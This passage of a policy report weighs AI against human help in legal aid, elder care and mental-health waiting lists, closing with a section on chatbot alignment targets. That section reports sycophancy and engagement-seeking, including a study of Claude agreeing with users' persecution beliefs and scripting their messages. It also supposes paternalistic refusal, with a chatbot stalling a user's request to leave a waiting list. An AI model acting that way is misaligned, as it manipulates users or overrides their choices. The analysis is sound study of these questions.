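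Managers should decide in advance what would make them reverse the change, because it is harder to be strict once the savings are in the budget. Good reasons would include:

- a confirmed reply that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, which should take the chatbot offline the same day
- people who ask for a human waiting longer than they did before the launch
- a fall in the share of people in danger who reach a crisis line or emergency service
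- fewer contacts from children or regular callers, with no sign that they need less help
- a crisis line reporting that it can't keep up with the referrals.

The helpline has to keep its staff and volunteers until the trial is over, so that the organization can go back to it if the chatbot fails. When NEDA switched off its chatbot, Tessa, its helpline was already winding down, and by 2 June 2023 NEDA had neither a chatbot nor a helpline.

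## Judging AI in legal aid

A legal aid lawyer can advise a client and also act for her, for example by settling with a landlord or speaking in court. AI can now do much of the explaining and drafting, but it can't act for a client in this way.

### How much legal aid there is

The American offices that LSC funds turn away about half of the eligible people who apply and give most of the rest only advice or brief help. Many other people never apply. LSC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* estimates that 92% of low-income Americans' civil legal problems get no legal help or not enough.

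Congress gave LSC $540 million for 2026, a 3.6% cut. The White House had proposed abolishing LSC, and a House subcommittee had proposed a 46% cut, according to LSC's *In bipartisan show of support, House passes $540M for legal services*. For 2027, the White House again wants to close LSC, and the House Appropriations Committee has approved $268 million. Poggio (2026), in *LSC Decries House Subcommittee's Proposed Budget Cut*, reports that this would be LSC's lowest appropriation since 1983. Congress hasn't settled the final figure. A stopgap law funds 2027 spending for now, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it.

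The biggest cut to civil legal aid in England and Wales came in 2013, when an Act of Parliament removed most debt, welfare benefit and private family cases. People with these problems usually can't get a state-funded lawyer however poor they are, and many go to Citizens Advice, a network of charities. It gave one-to-one advice to more than 2.5 million people in 2022–23, according to *Caddy*, an AI project summary from the British government's technology department, DSIT.

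### Tools for staff and tools for the public

A legal aid office can help more clients if its staff use AI. A lawyer who drafts letters faster has time for another client, provided the office keeps her job and uses the saved time to take on more clients. A chatbot that advises the public directly can reach people the office would have turned away. But it also reaches people who could have had a lawyer, and the office may never learn that they had a case.

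Staff tools alone are unlikely to close the gap. If an office spends ten hours on each client and AI saves one of those hours, the office can take 11% more clients. To also take everyone it now turns away, it would have to cut the time to about five hours per client.

Chien and Kim's *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2025) describes an early field study in which 91 people got up to two months of access to paid AI tools. A random subset also got extra support, such as office hours and examples from colleagues. Of the participants, 90% reported higher productivity, though only a quarter described the increase as medium to high, according to Law360's *Study Sees Promise for Gen AI Tools in Closing Justice Gap*. Participants mostly used the tools for lower-risk work such as summaries, translation and first drafts.

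People who got the extra support did better on a range of measures. But the study randomised the support, not the AI, and relied on participants' own estimates of their productivity, so it can't show whether offices served more clients. Chien and Kim think that tools for the public, designed under the direction of legal aid lawyers, may do more to increase the number of people served. Even so, 74% of legal aid professionals surveyed by the legal software company Everlaw for its *Access to Justice AI landscape* said they already used AI.

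The British trial is more informative because it compared advisers with and without Caddy, a tool that searches trusted guidance and drafts answers to advisers' questions. A supervisor checks each draft before the adviser uses it. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices and says clients always speak to a human. DSIT reports that 80% of the drafts needed no revision and that checked answers came back in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's problem.

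These results are promising, but a ratio of 1.5 could mean a rise from 20% to 30% of clients or from 60% to 90%. The supervisor's time also limits how far Caddy can expand. If each check takes two minutes, one supervisor can approve at most 30 answers an hour, and fewer when drafts need correcting. The UK government's *Frontline services* now lists Caddy as live and says it halved response times. Whether Citizens Advice used the saved time to see more people is a separate question, as it was for the NHS intake tools.

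### How good the advice is without a lawyer

Most American states let anyone give general legal information but allow only lawyers to apply the law to a particular person's situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) used 65 court decisions about people who had broken this rule to test 23 chatbots released since 2023. It classified 58.4% of the responses as legal advice that only a lawyer may give. Newer chatbots gave more of this advice and referred people to lawyers less often. Claude Fable 5, from 2026, gave far more of it than Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025. Between those releases, Anthropic dropped its instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice.

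Advice can break a licensing rule and still be good, so Escher and colleagues also asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each. The lawyers found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. They worried more about chatbots failing to ask for essential facts than about invented cases. In immigration cases, for example, some chatbots suggested steps that could bring a migrant to the attention of officials trying to deport them. The review didn't compare the chatbots with an overstretched legal aid office or with no help, so it can't show who would have been better off without them.

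Missing facts are a particular problem for people without legal training. In a small experiment in *LexPilot* (2026), 16 Chinese students read about a real case and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 86.6% of the key details, and the other students included 68.1%. When key details are missing, a chatbot could correctly answer the question it was asked and still give the wrong advice for the person's case.

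Test scores can hide this kind of failure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but its written answers scored only 0.45 out of 1 on an automatic measure of correctness. That measure compares each answer with a reference answer, so the score doesn't mean that more than half were wrong. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how models interpret leases, improvements to the system greatly reduced serious failures but barely changed its accuracy score. An office that chose a tool by its accuracy would have overlooked most of that improvement.

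Newer models will do better on many of these tests, but long legal tasks were still difficult for AI in October. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the best model that month fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in a test of multi-step legal work.

Users rarely make up for these weaknesses by checking the answers they get. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) studied Reddit users who had asked AI for legal advice and found that only a minority compared answers from several models. Some acted on advice because it was reassuring and sounded like a lawyer's.

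### More people in court without a lawyer

Americans have started filing many more federal lawsuits without lawyers. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners' cases, averaged about 23,200 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. Their share of civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

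AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise, though these figures don't prove it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that consumer debt has also grown, and that self-represented filings rose by nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the last major recession. But the 2025 figure is 79% above the earlier average, which is hard to explain by debt alone. The increase is concentrated in cases where drafting the complaint is much of the work, and almost absent from fields such as patents. Zhang and colleagues compared these filings with prisoners' petitions in the same districts and found that self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison.

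Zhang and colleagues set out a simple model of who these people might be. Someone with a claim can hire a lawyer, file alone or give up. Let d be the cost of the effort of drafting, m the share of that cost that AI removes, f the lawyer's fee, and q_S and q_L the chances of success alone and with a lawyer. People file alone when the value of their claim lies between two limits:

Lower limit = (1 − m)d / q_S

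Upper limit = (f − (1 − m)d) / (q_L − q_S)

Suppose drafting a claim alone takes effort worth $1,000, a lawyer charges $4,000, and the chance of success is 20% alone and 60% with a lawyer. Without AI, people file alone if their claim is worth between $5,000 and $7,500. If AI removes 80% of the drafting cost, that range becomes $1,000 to $9,500. People with claims worth $1,000 to $5,000 would otherwise have given up, so their use of AI is expansion. People with claims worth $7,500 to $9,500 would otherwise have hired a lawyer, so their use is substitution, and their chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%. In this model, nobody would turn down a free legal aid lawyer to save money, though in practice some might do so to avoid a wait.

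Most of the new filings appear to add to lawyers' cases rather than replace them. Lawyers are filing roughly as many cases as before, and Zhang and colleagues found that household spending on legal services remained above its pre-pandemic trend. But Shah and Levy note that the number of cases filed by lawyers could also stay level if some people dropped their lawyers and new clients took their place.

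But the new filers aren't mainly legal aid's usual clients. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had court fees waived because they couldn't afford them fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with his filing counts, this suggests that only about a quarter of the additional filings came from people with waivers. Almost all of the growth is also among people who sue, whereas tenants facing eviction are defendants, usually in state courts. Shah and Levy found that the number of cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell slightly.

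### Whether they win, and who pays for the extra filings

Outcomes per case have changed little. In Shah and Levy's data, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards, and outright wins stayed below 1%. But because there are more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900. If those settlements were worth having, several hundred more people a quarter got something from going to court.

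Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI in the wording of complaints, such as unusually even sentence lengths. Complaints with strong signs cited more law, but judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have harmed these cases, or it may have helped people file weak claims they would otherwise have dropped. The comparison covers only finished cases, and the method flags some complaints that people wrote themselves.

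None of these studies measures how often AI puts errors into filings, though Shah and Levy plan to look for invented citations. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a federal judge in New York, described seeing better complaints from people without lawyers, but also a brief that seemed sensible but cited cases that didn't exist.

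Courts and opponents have to handle much of the extra work. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded steps) per court in their first 180 days than before AI, partly because each case had 38% more entries. Only Congress can add federal judges, so the extra work takes time from other cases. An insurer is suing OpenAI, alleging that a claimant used ChatGPT to draft dozens of court filings against the insurer. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool and can't practise law.

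### One eviction case, three ways

A hypothetical tenant in Memphis, Tennessee, owes $2,300 in rent and has just received an eviction summons. The table shows what would happen to her with no help, with a chatbot alone, and with an adviser who uses AI under a lawyer's supervision.

| Task | No help | AI alone | AI with a supervised adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the summons | She may miss the deadline | AI explains it | The adviser also checks the date and local rules |
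| Answer the landlord's claim | She may file nothing | AI drafts an answer and she files it | The adviser asks for missing facts and a lawyer approves the answer |
| Find money for the rent | She has to know where to apply | AI suggests funds and helps with forms | The adviser applies and follows up |
| Negotiate | She faces the landlord's lawyer alone | She negotiates with suggestions from AI | A lawyer negotiates for her |
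| Speak at the hearing | She speaks, if she goes | She speaks | A lawyer speaks for her |

The first two rows matter a great deal. Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026) reports that more than half of tenants facing eviction in Los Angeles in 2023 never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, which means the tenant lost without contesting the case. A chatbot that got a tenant to answer in time could also lead her to human help. In *No Right to Counsel*, Martin and von Geldern (2026) studied 970 eviction cases in Washington State, where poor tenants have a right to a lawyer, and found that tenants who filed a written response were much more likely to get a lawyer. Better-organised tenants may be more likely both to respond and to get a lawyer, so the response may not be the cause.

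The closest trial of software alone had less encouraging results. Researchers in Arizona gave tenants a link to a website that explained possible defences and filled in answers automatically. *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025) reports that the website improved neither attendance nor outcomes overall. Hispanic tenants became more likely to face an order removing them from their homes, possibly because they contested cases they would otherwise have settled and their landlords retaliated. Unlike the website, a modern chatbot can ask questions and adapt to the answers, but it could provoke the same reaction from landlords if it encourages a tenant to fight when she would do better to settle.

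AI can still work as a substitute for human help. Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See* reports that Lynn White, a Californian tenant, lost a jury trial over her eviction, stopped working with a tenant advocacy network and then won on appeal with help from ChatGPT and the AI search tool Perplexity. Tenants who rely on AI this way and lose are less likely to make the news.

The value of a lawyer is better established, though it depends on what other help is available. *Legal Assistance for Evictions* (Caspi and Rafkin, 2024) compared 307 Memphis tenants, randomly chosen to be offered a lawyer, with 833 others. Without a lawyer, 61% had an eviction judgment against them within 180 days, and having a lawyer cut that share by 22.5 percentage points. Lawyers reduced judgments by about 37 points while a fund that paid overdue rent was open, but by only 8 after it closed partway through the trial, and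 the smaller reduction could have been due to chance.

Once the fund closed, replacing the lawyer with a chatbot might have made little difference to whether the tenant lost her case within six months. She could still have been worse off, because tenants surveyed in that period valued a lawyer at $691 on average, about twice the price. Many valued a lawyer for reducing stress or helping with negotiation. A city that wants to prevent evictions should probably pay for rent relief and for someone who can secure it, and use AI to speed up the applications.

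AI can also help tenants who never look for help. Stanford researchers and the Los Angeles court are piloting a tool that helps court staff find legal errors before entering default judgments, and another that refers people to legal help. In that court, about 92% of landlords and 14% of tenants have lawyers, so a referral will achieve little unless the office that receives it can take the case.

### Whether AI gives funders a reason to cut

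Nothing in the current budget debate shows that AI prompted the proposed cuts. According to Law360, the White House says closing LSC would promote fiscal responsibility and help "redefine the proper role of the federal government." President Trump's first administration proposed abolishing LSC in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and the English cuts came even earlier. AI could still make such cuts easier to defend.

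Scheree Gilchrist, the chief innovation officer of Legal Aid of North Carolina, says in LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025) that the field will never "lawyer ourselves" out of the crisis. Gilchrist wants AI to extend what the organisation's lawyers can do, but a budget committee could use the same words to argue for fewer lawyers.

Gilchrist is probably right about the total need, since so many people never apply. LSC's budget request suggests that lawyers could serve those who do apply if they had enough funding. LSC wants about $2.1 billion, four times its current budget, to serve the eligible people whom offices now turn away. The increase of about $1.6 billion is roughly $890 for each of about 1.8 million people. Congress has shown no sign of paying it, so most of them will have AI or no help for the foreseeable future.

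The House proposal would affect people who get help now. LSC warns in *House advances funding bill* (2026) that more than 2.8 million people could lose access to legal help. That is only about $97 of lost funding per person, so LSC must be counting people differently here, perhaps by including whole households. But an office that depended entirely on LSC would have to halve the time it spends on each client to serve the same number. Nothing in Chien and Kim's study or the Caddy trial suggests that AI can halve the time needed for a contested eviction. The office could still report a record number of people served if it put a chatbot on its website, so funders should ask separately how many clients had a lawyer negotiate or appear in court for them.

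## Judging AI in the care of older people

A care worker might provide physical care (lifting a woman out of bed), monitoring (checking on her during the night) and company (chatting with her over breakfast). Machines can do much more of some of these than of others.

Physical care is the hardest to automate. Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, cite research on robots that let some people eat with less help, bathing systems that do part of a carer's work, and lifting machines that reduce the strain on carers' backs. Each device handles one task, usually with a worker present. Monitoring is easier, since sensors can alert staff when a resident falls and an AI system can phone someone who lives alone to ask whether she has eaten, but a person still has to come when something is wrong. AI can most easily provide company, though this is also the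 hardest kind of care to evaluate.

### Robots and jobs in Japanese nursing homes

Some of the best evidence on whether machines replace carers comes from Japan. Eggleston and colleagues used a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Monitoring robots were the most common (14.9% of homes), followed by lifting aids (7.7%), devices that help residents move, wash or use the toilet (5.3%), and communication robots (2.8%).

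Eggleston and colleagues used differences in subsidies to estimate how robots affect staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading, because a shortage of staff may lead a home to buy a robot. From 2015, some prefectures subsidised robots, typically paying half the cost, up to about $1,000. By 2017, prefectures planned to subsidise between zero and 1.16 robots per nursing home, and homes in generous prefectures were more likely to have one. If homes in those prefectures were otherwise like homes elsewhere, robots probably explain the difference in staffing. Labour markets were similar in prefectures with and without subsidies, and the researchers controlled for other subsidies, such as money for recruiting workers.

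The table shows the estimated effect of having at least one robot on the number of staff.

| Staff | All contracts | Regular contracts | Non-regular contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | +32% | −8% (not significant) | +189% |
| Nurses | +47% | 0% (not significant) | +119% |
| All employees | +29% | −4% (not significant) | +114% |

(Eggleston and colleagues report smaller increases, such as 28% for care workers and 39% for nurses, because they read percentages directly off a logarithmic scale, which is accurate only for small changes.)

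These effects are too large to take at face value. A home counted as having robots even if it had only one, and one bed sensor is unlikely to triple the number of part-time carers. The simple comparison found only about 4% more care workers at homes with robots, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attribute this smaller figure to homes with hiring problems buying more robots, which would hide some of the benefit.

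Even if the number of staff rose, residents may not have received more care. All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who often work part-time, and the survey didn't record hours. For example, a home with 30 carers working 40 hours a week and 12 working 20 hours provides 1,440 hours of care a week. If it changed to 24 carers working 40 hours and 30 working 16 hours, it would have 29% more carers but provide the same number of hours.

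The homes' finances also suggest that hours rose less than headcount. Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth, and most homes were nearly full and charged government-set prices, so they probably could not have paid for many more hours. The estimate for regular care workers is compatible with anything from a 27% fall to a 17% rise, although Stanford University's *How robots are easing Japan’s elder care worker shortage* (2026) describes the robots as boosting employment "without displacing workers."

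The evidence on working conditions is more encouraging. Robots made managers 26 percentage points less likely to call staff retention a problem, although turnover didn't fall significantly. An earlier version of the study, by Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, also found lower monthly pay among regular nurses. They interpreted this as a sign of a lighter workload, but nurses might not see lower pay as an improvement.

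The main source on quality of care is a later survey by the same team, reported in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024). It followed homes from 2020 to 2022 and found that those with robots restrained residents less and had fewer pressure ulcers. Staff also shifted their effort towards "human touch" tasks. However, a research brief by the same team reports more falls in homes that used mobility robots. These are all correlations, and a well-run home might both buy robots and prevent pressure ulcers.

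### Whether the result would hold elsewhere

Robots could increase employment by making care work possible for more people. If a machine does the heaviest lifting, someone with a bad back may be able to stay in the job. Japanese care homes needed such workers, because care had about twice as many job offers per applicant as the economy as a whole. The homes are also nonprofits by law and compete on quality rather than price, which gives them a reason to put saved time back into care.

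A for-profit chain with no vacancies might use the saved time to cut a shift. As with software in therapy services, the effect on care depends on what managers do with the time. Staffing rules do little to prevent such cuts unless homes are already close to the minimum. Japan requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but ordinary nursing homes in the survey averaged one for every 1.2, so they could have cut more than half of these staff and still met the requirement.

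Subsidies matter too, because a home that has to buy robots out of its own budget may cut wages or jobs to pay for them. The robots of 2017 did single tasks, but a machine that could get someone up, washed and dressed by itself would give managers a much stronger reason to cut jobs.

Robots can also create work. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in a Japanese care home that tried a lifting robot called Hug, a robotic seal called Paro and a humanoid called Pepper. In *Relatives and Robots*, Wright told Danely that staff had to clean, store, update and move the machines, which took them away from residents. More than 80% of the care workers reported back pain, but they rejected Hug because they wanted to care with their own hands. One thought the robot moved people "like a piece of luggage." The staff did accept tablets for keeping records, and the home later adopted robotic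 vacuum cleaners. Vogt and Koenig, who visited Japanese care facilities in 2019, concluded that record-keeping software saved staff more time than robots did.

Managers are more enthusiastic. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 of them in 2020, over 85% agreed that lifting robots reduce the physical burden on workers. But managers may never have to fetch the robots from storage themselves. Wright's findings come from one home, which didn't try monitoring robots, the most common kind. In a Japanese government survey, 42% of workers who had used monitoring robots reported less mental strain, and 32% said they made fewer visits to residents' rooms. Fewer visits may let residents sleep, but residents who are awake at night might have welcomed a visit.

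### Check-in calls and companions

South Korea uses AI on a large scale to check on older people at home. CareCall, from the technology company Naver, phones people who live alone and asks about their health, sleep and meals. It began in one district of Busan in 2021. About three years later it was in use in 128 of the country's 229 cities, counties and districts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's 'AI Check-in Calls' for Elderly Living Alone Adopted by Over Half*. The Star's *'They said AI saved me'* (2026) reports that the system sometimes cuts people off or makes things up, and that calls last two to five minutes. Weekly calls of that length add up to about two to four hours of conversation a year. Chung, a 77-year-old user, told The Star that, according to doctors, reaching hospital any later could have meant serious trouble.

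The evidence that the calls improve health is weak. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression*, followed 80 people with dementia, three-quarters of whom lived alone, through 31 weeks of twice-weekly calls. Median depression scores fell from 8.5 to 6 on a 15-point scale, and median memory scores rose from 3 to 4 out of 10. But the study had no control group, the team included Naver staff, and memory test scores can rise with practice.

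A larger study, *Who is left behind?* (Choi, Khor and colleagues, 2026), tracked whether 2,990 people in Jeongeup, a rural area, answered calls from CareCall after agreeing to use it. Over three months, 11.2% (about 335 people) never answered. People with low incomes or more physical limitations were more likely never to answer, while people who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression answered more of their calls. Unanswered calls create work for a welfare service because somebody has to find out whether the person is ignoring the phone or needs help.

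The calls may not relieve relatives much either. *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community* is a small study of an AI speaker and automated calls in rural South Korea. Family carers' average burden score fell from 17.1 to 16.2, a change that could be due to chance. Their burden was already fairly light before the program.

A randomised trial should give a better answer. The trial registry entry *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence care call service for older adults* (ISRCTN, 2025) describes how researchers in Seoul enrolled 400 people and assigned older participants to 12 weeks of AI calls or to usual care. The calls come from a rival to Naver's system. Both groups keep their home visits and phone calls from care staff, so the trial will show whether AI helps as an addition to human care, but not what would happen if a city replaced the visits.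 The researchers plan to publish by March 2027.

Some Korean organizations are expanding AI calls without waiting for the results. The Asia Business Daily's *LH to Expand Nationwide AI Care Call Service for Elderly Residents* reports that the public housing corporation is extending the calls across the country after a pilot with 1,200 tenants. It attributes the decision to growing demand for care and limited money and staff. The calls could expand care for tenants nobody was visiting, but they would take the place of human visits if they became a reason not to hire visitors.

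New York State's programme is smaller but involves much more conversation. Its Office for the Aging gives isolated older people ElliQ, a tabletop device that starts conversations, plays games and gives reminders. According to LeadingAge, people in the pilot used it for 23 minutes a day, six days a week. Fortune (2023) interviewed a user named Elicati, whose husband of 65 years had died the previous November. She wondered whether she "could have made it" through the following months without ElliQ. When she fell, the device heard her and called a neighbour, then her daughter.

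*NYS tests AI companionship program for seniors* (2023) reports that the state announced a 95% reduction in loneliness in August 2023. This figure deserves little weight because it came without a control group, and it's unclear whether loneliness scores fell by 95% or, more plausibly, 95% of the people asked felt less lonely. The number of users is also uncertain. According to the announcement, ElliQ was in more than 800 homes, but eight weeks later Fortune reported that just over 300 people had received one and that the state planned to deploy 834. The published figures also count conversations with the device, not visits from people.

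Controlled trials of similar technology have found much less benefit. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) combined eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Depression improved by 0.25 standard deviations, a small effect. Only three trials measured loneliness, and their combined result could mean anything from a very large benefit to a large harm. Programs built around mental exercises had more consistent effects than those built around companionship. Several of the devices predate today's language models.

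People can also make these calls. In a Hong Kong trial, retired volunteers phoned lonely older people who lived alone, were short of money and didn't use the internet. *Behavioral Activation and Mindfulness Interventions in Reducing Loneliness and Improving Well-Being* describes three kinds of call: mindfulness training, behavioural activation (encouraging people to do more rewarding activities) and friendly chat. Medical Dialogues' *Telephone-Based Behavioral Interventions Reduce Loneliness in Older Adults* reports that both structured programmes lasted only four weeks but had reduced loneliness more than chat after a year. A council considering AI calls should compare them with structured volunteer calls as well as with no calls, and should be wary of a system that only makes small talk.

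### Why human contact needs its own measure

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) explain in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* that loneliness is the gap between the relationships people want and those they have. A loneliness score can therefore improve because someone sees more people, takes comfort from a machine, or has stopped expecting visitors. In the Hong Kong trial, reduced isolation accounted for only 14% to 18% of the improvement in loneliness.

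Suppose a man gets three 40-minute visits a week from a care worker and a two-hour visit from his daughter, four hours in all. He starts receiving AI calls and enjoys them. The council drops one of the care worker's visits, and his daughter, reassured that something is checking on him, starts visiting only every other week. His human contact falls by 42%, to an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes a week. If his loneliness score improves slightly, the council will probably report a success.

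An older man might be content with fewer visits from his daughter, and his opinion should count for a lot. But visitors notice bruises, spoiled food and unopened bills, which a loneliness score doesn't measure. A daughter who visits less may also be slower to realise that her father needs more care.

Chen and colleagues measured loneliness and human contact in a survey of 427 older people in Guangzhou, China. People who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was largest among people with the weakest ties to family and friends. But among the AI users, those who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. Because the survey was done only once, it can't show whether AI use changed how much people saw others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through reduced human interaction. It's unclear whether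 this holds for people in their eighties, who may have few visitors to lose.

An evaluator should therefore count human contact hours, the weekly time other people spend with the older person, in person or by phone. The evaluator should total hours from paid carers, relatives and volunteers separately, because a council controls only some of them. Time talking to AI doesn't count, nor does staff time setting up a robot. Care agencies already log many of their visits, and a short monthly phone survey could cover relatives. In nursing homes, the equivalent is staff hours per resident per day, which Eggleston and colleagues didn't have, and the share of those hours spent with residents.

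More contact isn't always better. Contact hours rise when someone becomes ill, and they include visits from a rushed carer or a bullying son. Evaluators need a comparison group and should ask older people whether they are seeing the people they want to see. But if contact hours fall after AI is introduced and hold steady in similar places without it, evaluators shouldn't conclude from a better loneliness score alone that care has improved.

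### Simulated company for people with dementia

Care providers in Minnesota have used the humanoid robots Pepper and Nao with dementia patients, according to The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024). The main ethical objection is deception. ElliQ's co-founder, Dor Skuler, told WAMC (2023) that he designed the device to make clear that it is a robot, "not your friend." Most users can remember this, but someone with dementia may forget it within minutes and believe that a robotic seal is alive or that the voice on the phone is her daughter's. On this view, her pleasure doesn't excuse the deception, because she can no longer find out the truth for herself. The deception also benefits her family and the care home, who can feel that she has company.

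The reply is that many of these people would otherwise be alone. Taking the robotic seal away doesn't bring them a visitor, and the comfort it gives is real. Elicati's gratitude for ElliQ after her husband's death is hard to dismiss, though nothing in her account suggests that she has dementia. Some people with dementia do understand what they are talking to. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health Research and Care* describes a study in which eight people with early dementia used a conversational AI for about a month. They liked its novelty, but wanted more meaningful conversation and stressed that it couldn't replace human connection.

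The reply is persuasive when nobody is available to visit. It is much weaker when it comes from a care home that leaves a woman with a robot so that a carer can cover two floors, because the home helped create the shortage, as a ministry does when it underfunds therapy.

A home that uses such a robot should tell her the truth whenever she asks, and take the robot away if it frightens her or she pushes it aside, even if she agreed to it a year earlier. It should also record how much time staff spend with her, so her family can see whether the robot fills empty hours or replaces visits from carers.

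## Choosing what the AI system should aim for

Someone who talks to a chatbot while waiting for a therapist may also get its advice on whether to keep waiting. That advice depends partly on the chatbot's alignment target, which is what its developer trains and tests it to aim for. A target that suits people with good access to human help can fail people with little or none.

### How a target gets into a model

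Developers usually begin by writing down the behaviour they want. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. The document affects a model only once the developer uses it in training. In Anthropic's method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to the constitution, so Anthropic doesn't have to rely only on human feedback (Fortune, 2026).

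Human feedback mostly comes from raters who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to write replies like the ones they picked. But raters can judge only what is on the screen. A rater who could see a therapist next week will like a kind reply that ends by recommending one, without knowing that the person asking has no such option.

Developers then test the model, and they are most likely to fix the failures that their tests detect. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests for new models. Those tests had focused on suicide and self-harm, so a model could have become better at keeping lonely people talking without scoring worse on them.

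Unless someone accounts for local differences in available help when writing the document, the raters' instructions or the tests, the model will learn to give the same advice in a city with many therapists as in a county with none.

### Five targets and one patient

Suppose a man with moderate depression is on an 18-week waiting list for therapy and talks to a chatbot most evenings. In week six he feels somewhat better and asks it to help him write an email giving up his place. The chatbot's reply will depend on the goal it has been given. The goal will also affect its reply if he lives where he can't reach or afford any therapist and asks what he should do about his depression.

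Immediate approval or engagement is the easiest target to measure, because a developer can count thumbs-up ratings, minutes of use and return visits. But people often approve of replies that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be weakening people's control over their own lives. The signs included agreeing with users who believed they were being persecuted and scripting personal messages that users seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more of these signs. Users may just rate personal conversations more generously, but training on those ratings would still reinforce the behavior.

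A chatbot that aimed for approval would probably congratulate the man and write a warm email. His decision would also increase engagement, since he would have nobody else to talk to in week 18. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that developers' business incentives could lead AI systems to exploit users' emotions for engagement or revenue. Engagement is a slightly better target if the man has no therapist, because a program he stops opening can't help him. But his visits count the same whether he is practising a new skill or going over the same regrets every night.

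The developer could instead aim for the stated request and ask raters whether the chatbot did what the person wanted. This treats him as an adult who can run his own life, but the chatbot would write the email without mentioning what he might lose. If he relapses in week ten and rejoins the list, he will see a therapist in week 28 instead of week 18.

In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. Recent models almost never encouraged suicide. But a model can miss the reason for a request when it treats the person's situation as a practical task, and many of the remaining worrying replies came about this way, for example when a model helped to write farewell notes.

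Long-term interest is closer to what most people would want from a good friend. A developer could measure the man's symptoms after a year, or ask him then which reply he would have preferred. But developers replace models every few months, so they have to predict his interests, and acting on a prediction can become paternalistic. The chatbot might decide that he is too depressed to judge and keep finding reasons not to write the email. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage of the current Model Spec in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." OpenAI's example is a user who may regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility but shouldn't act as though the user had already changed his mind.

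For the man on the waiting list, this means the chatbot should tell him that improvement at six weeks doesn't always last, and suggest that he ask the clinic whether he can postpone instead of leaving the list. If he still wants to give up his place, the chatbot should write the email.

A developer could also aim for the system to follow the norms of a professional role and have clinicians rate its replies. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 expert evaluations of replies to real patients' questions. The experts often rated replies from models such as GPT-4 higher in quality than those from online therapists, but they also frequently flagged the models' replies as unsafe, for instance for giving medical advice without authority. Clinicians can therefore catch problems that an overall impression of quality would miss.

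But professional norms assume that the professional has colleagues. A therapist who can't treat someone should refer him to another clinician, which helps only if there is one. For the man with no service in reach, a better model might be a community health worker who does what she can because there is nobody else to call. A developer that chooses this target still has to decide which profession's norms to follow, and where.

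The last candidate is the effect on human services as a whole. A developer would measure it with the figures used to detect diversion, such as funded posts and the share of vacated places that go to new patients. The chatbot's advice would then have to account for how the man's email affects the clinic. If the clinic would give his place to someone else, persuading him to stay keeps that person waiting. If the funder would treat the empty place as a reason to cut funding, his leaving could do lasting damage. The right advice depends on the reuse share, r, but neither he nor the chatbot has that figure.

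| Target | He asks for help giving up his place | He has no service in reach and asks what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or engagement | It congratulates him and writes the email | It comforts him every evening, whether or not he improves |
| Stated request | It writes the email and nothing more | It lists ways to treat depression, but may not ask how bad his is |
| Long-term interest | It raises the risk of relapse, but may resist too long | It helps him build a routine and see friends, but may push a plan he doesn't want |
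| Professional norms | It suggests speaking to the clinic first | It may refer him to a therapist who doesn't exist |
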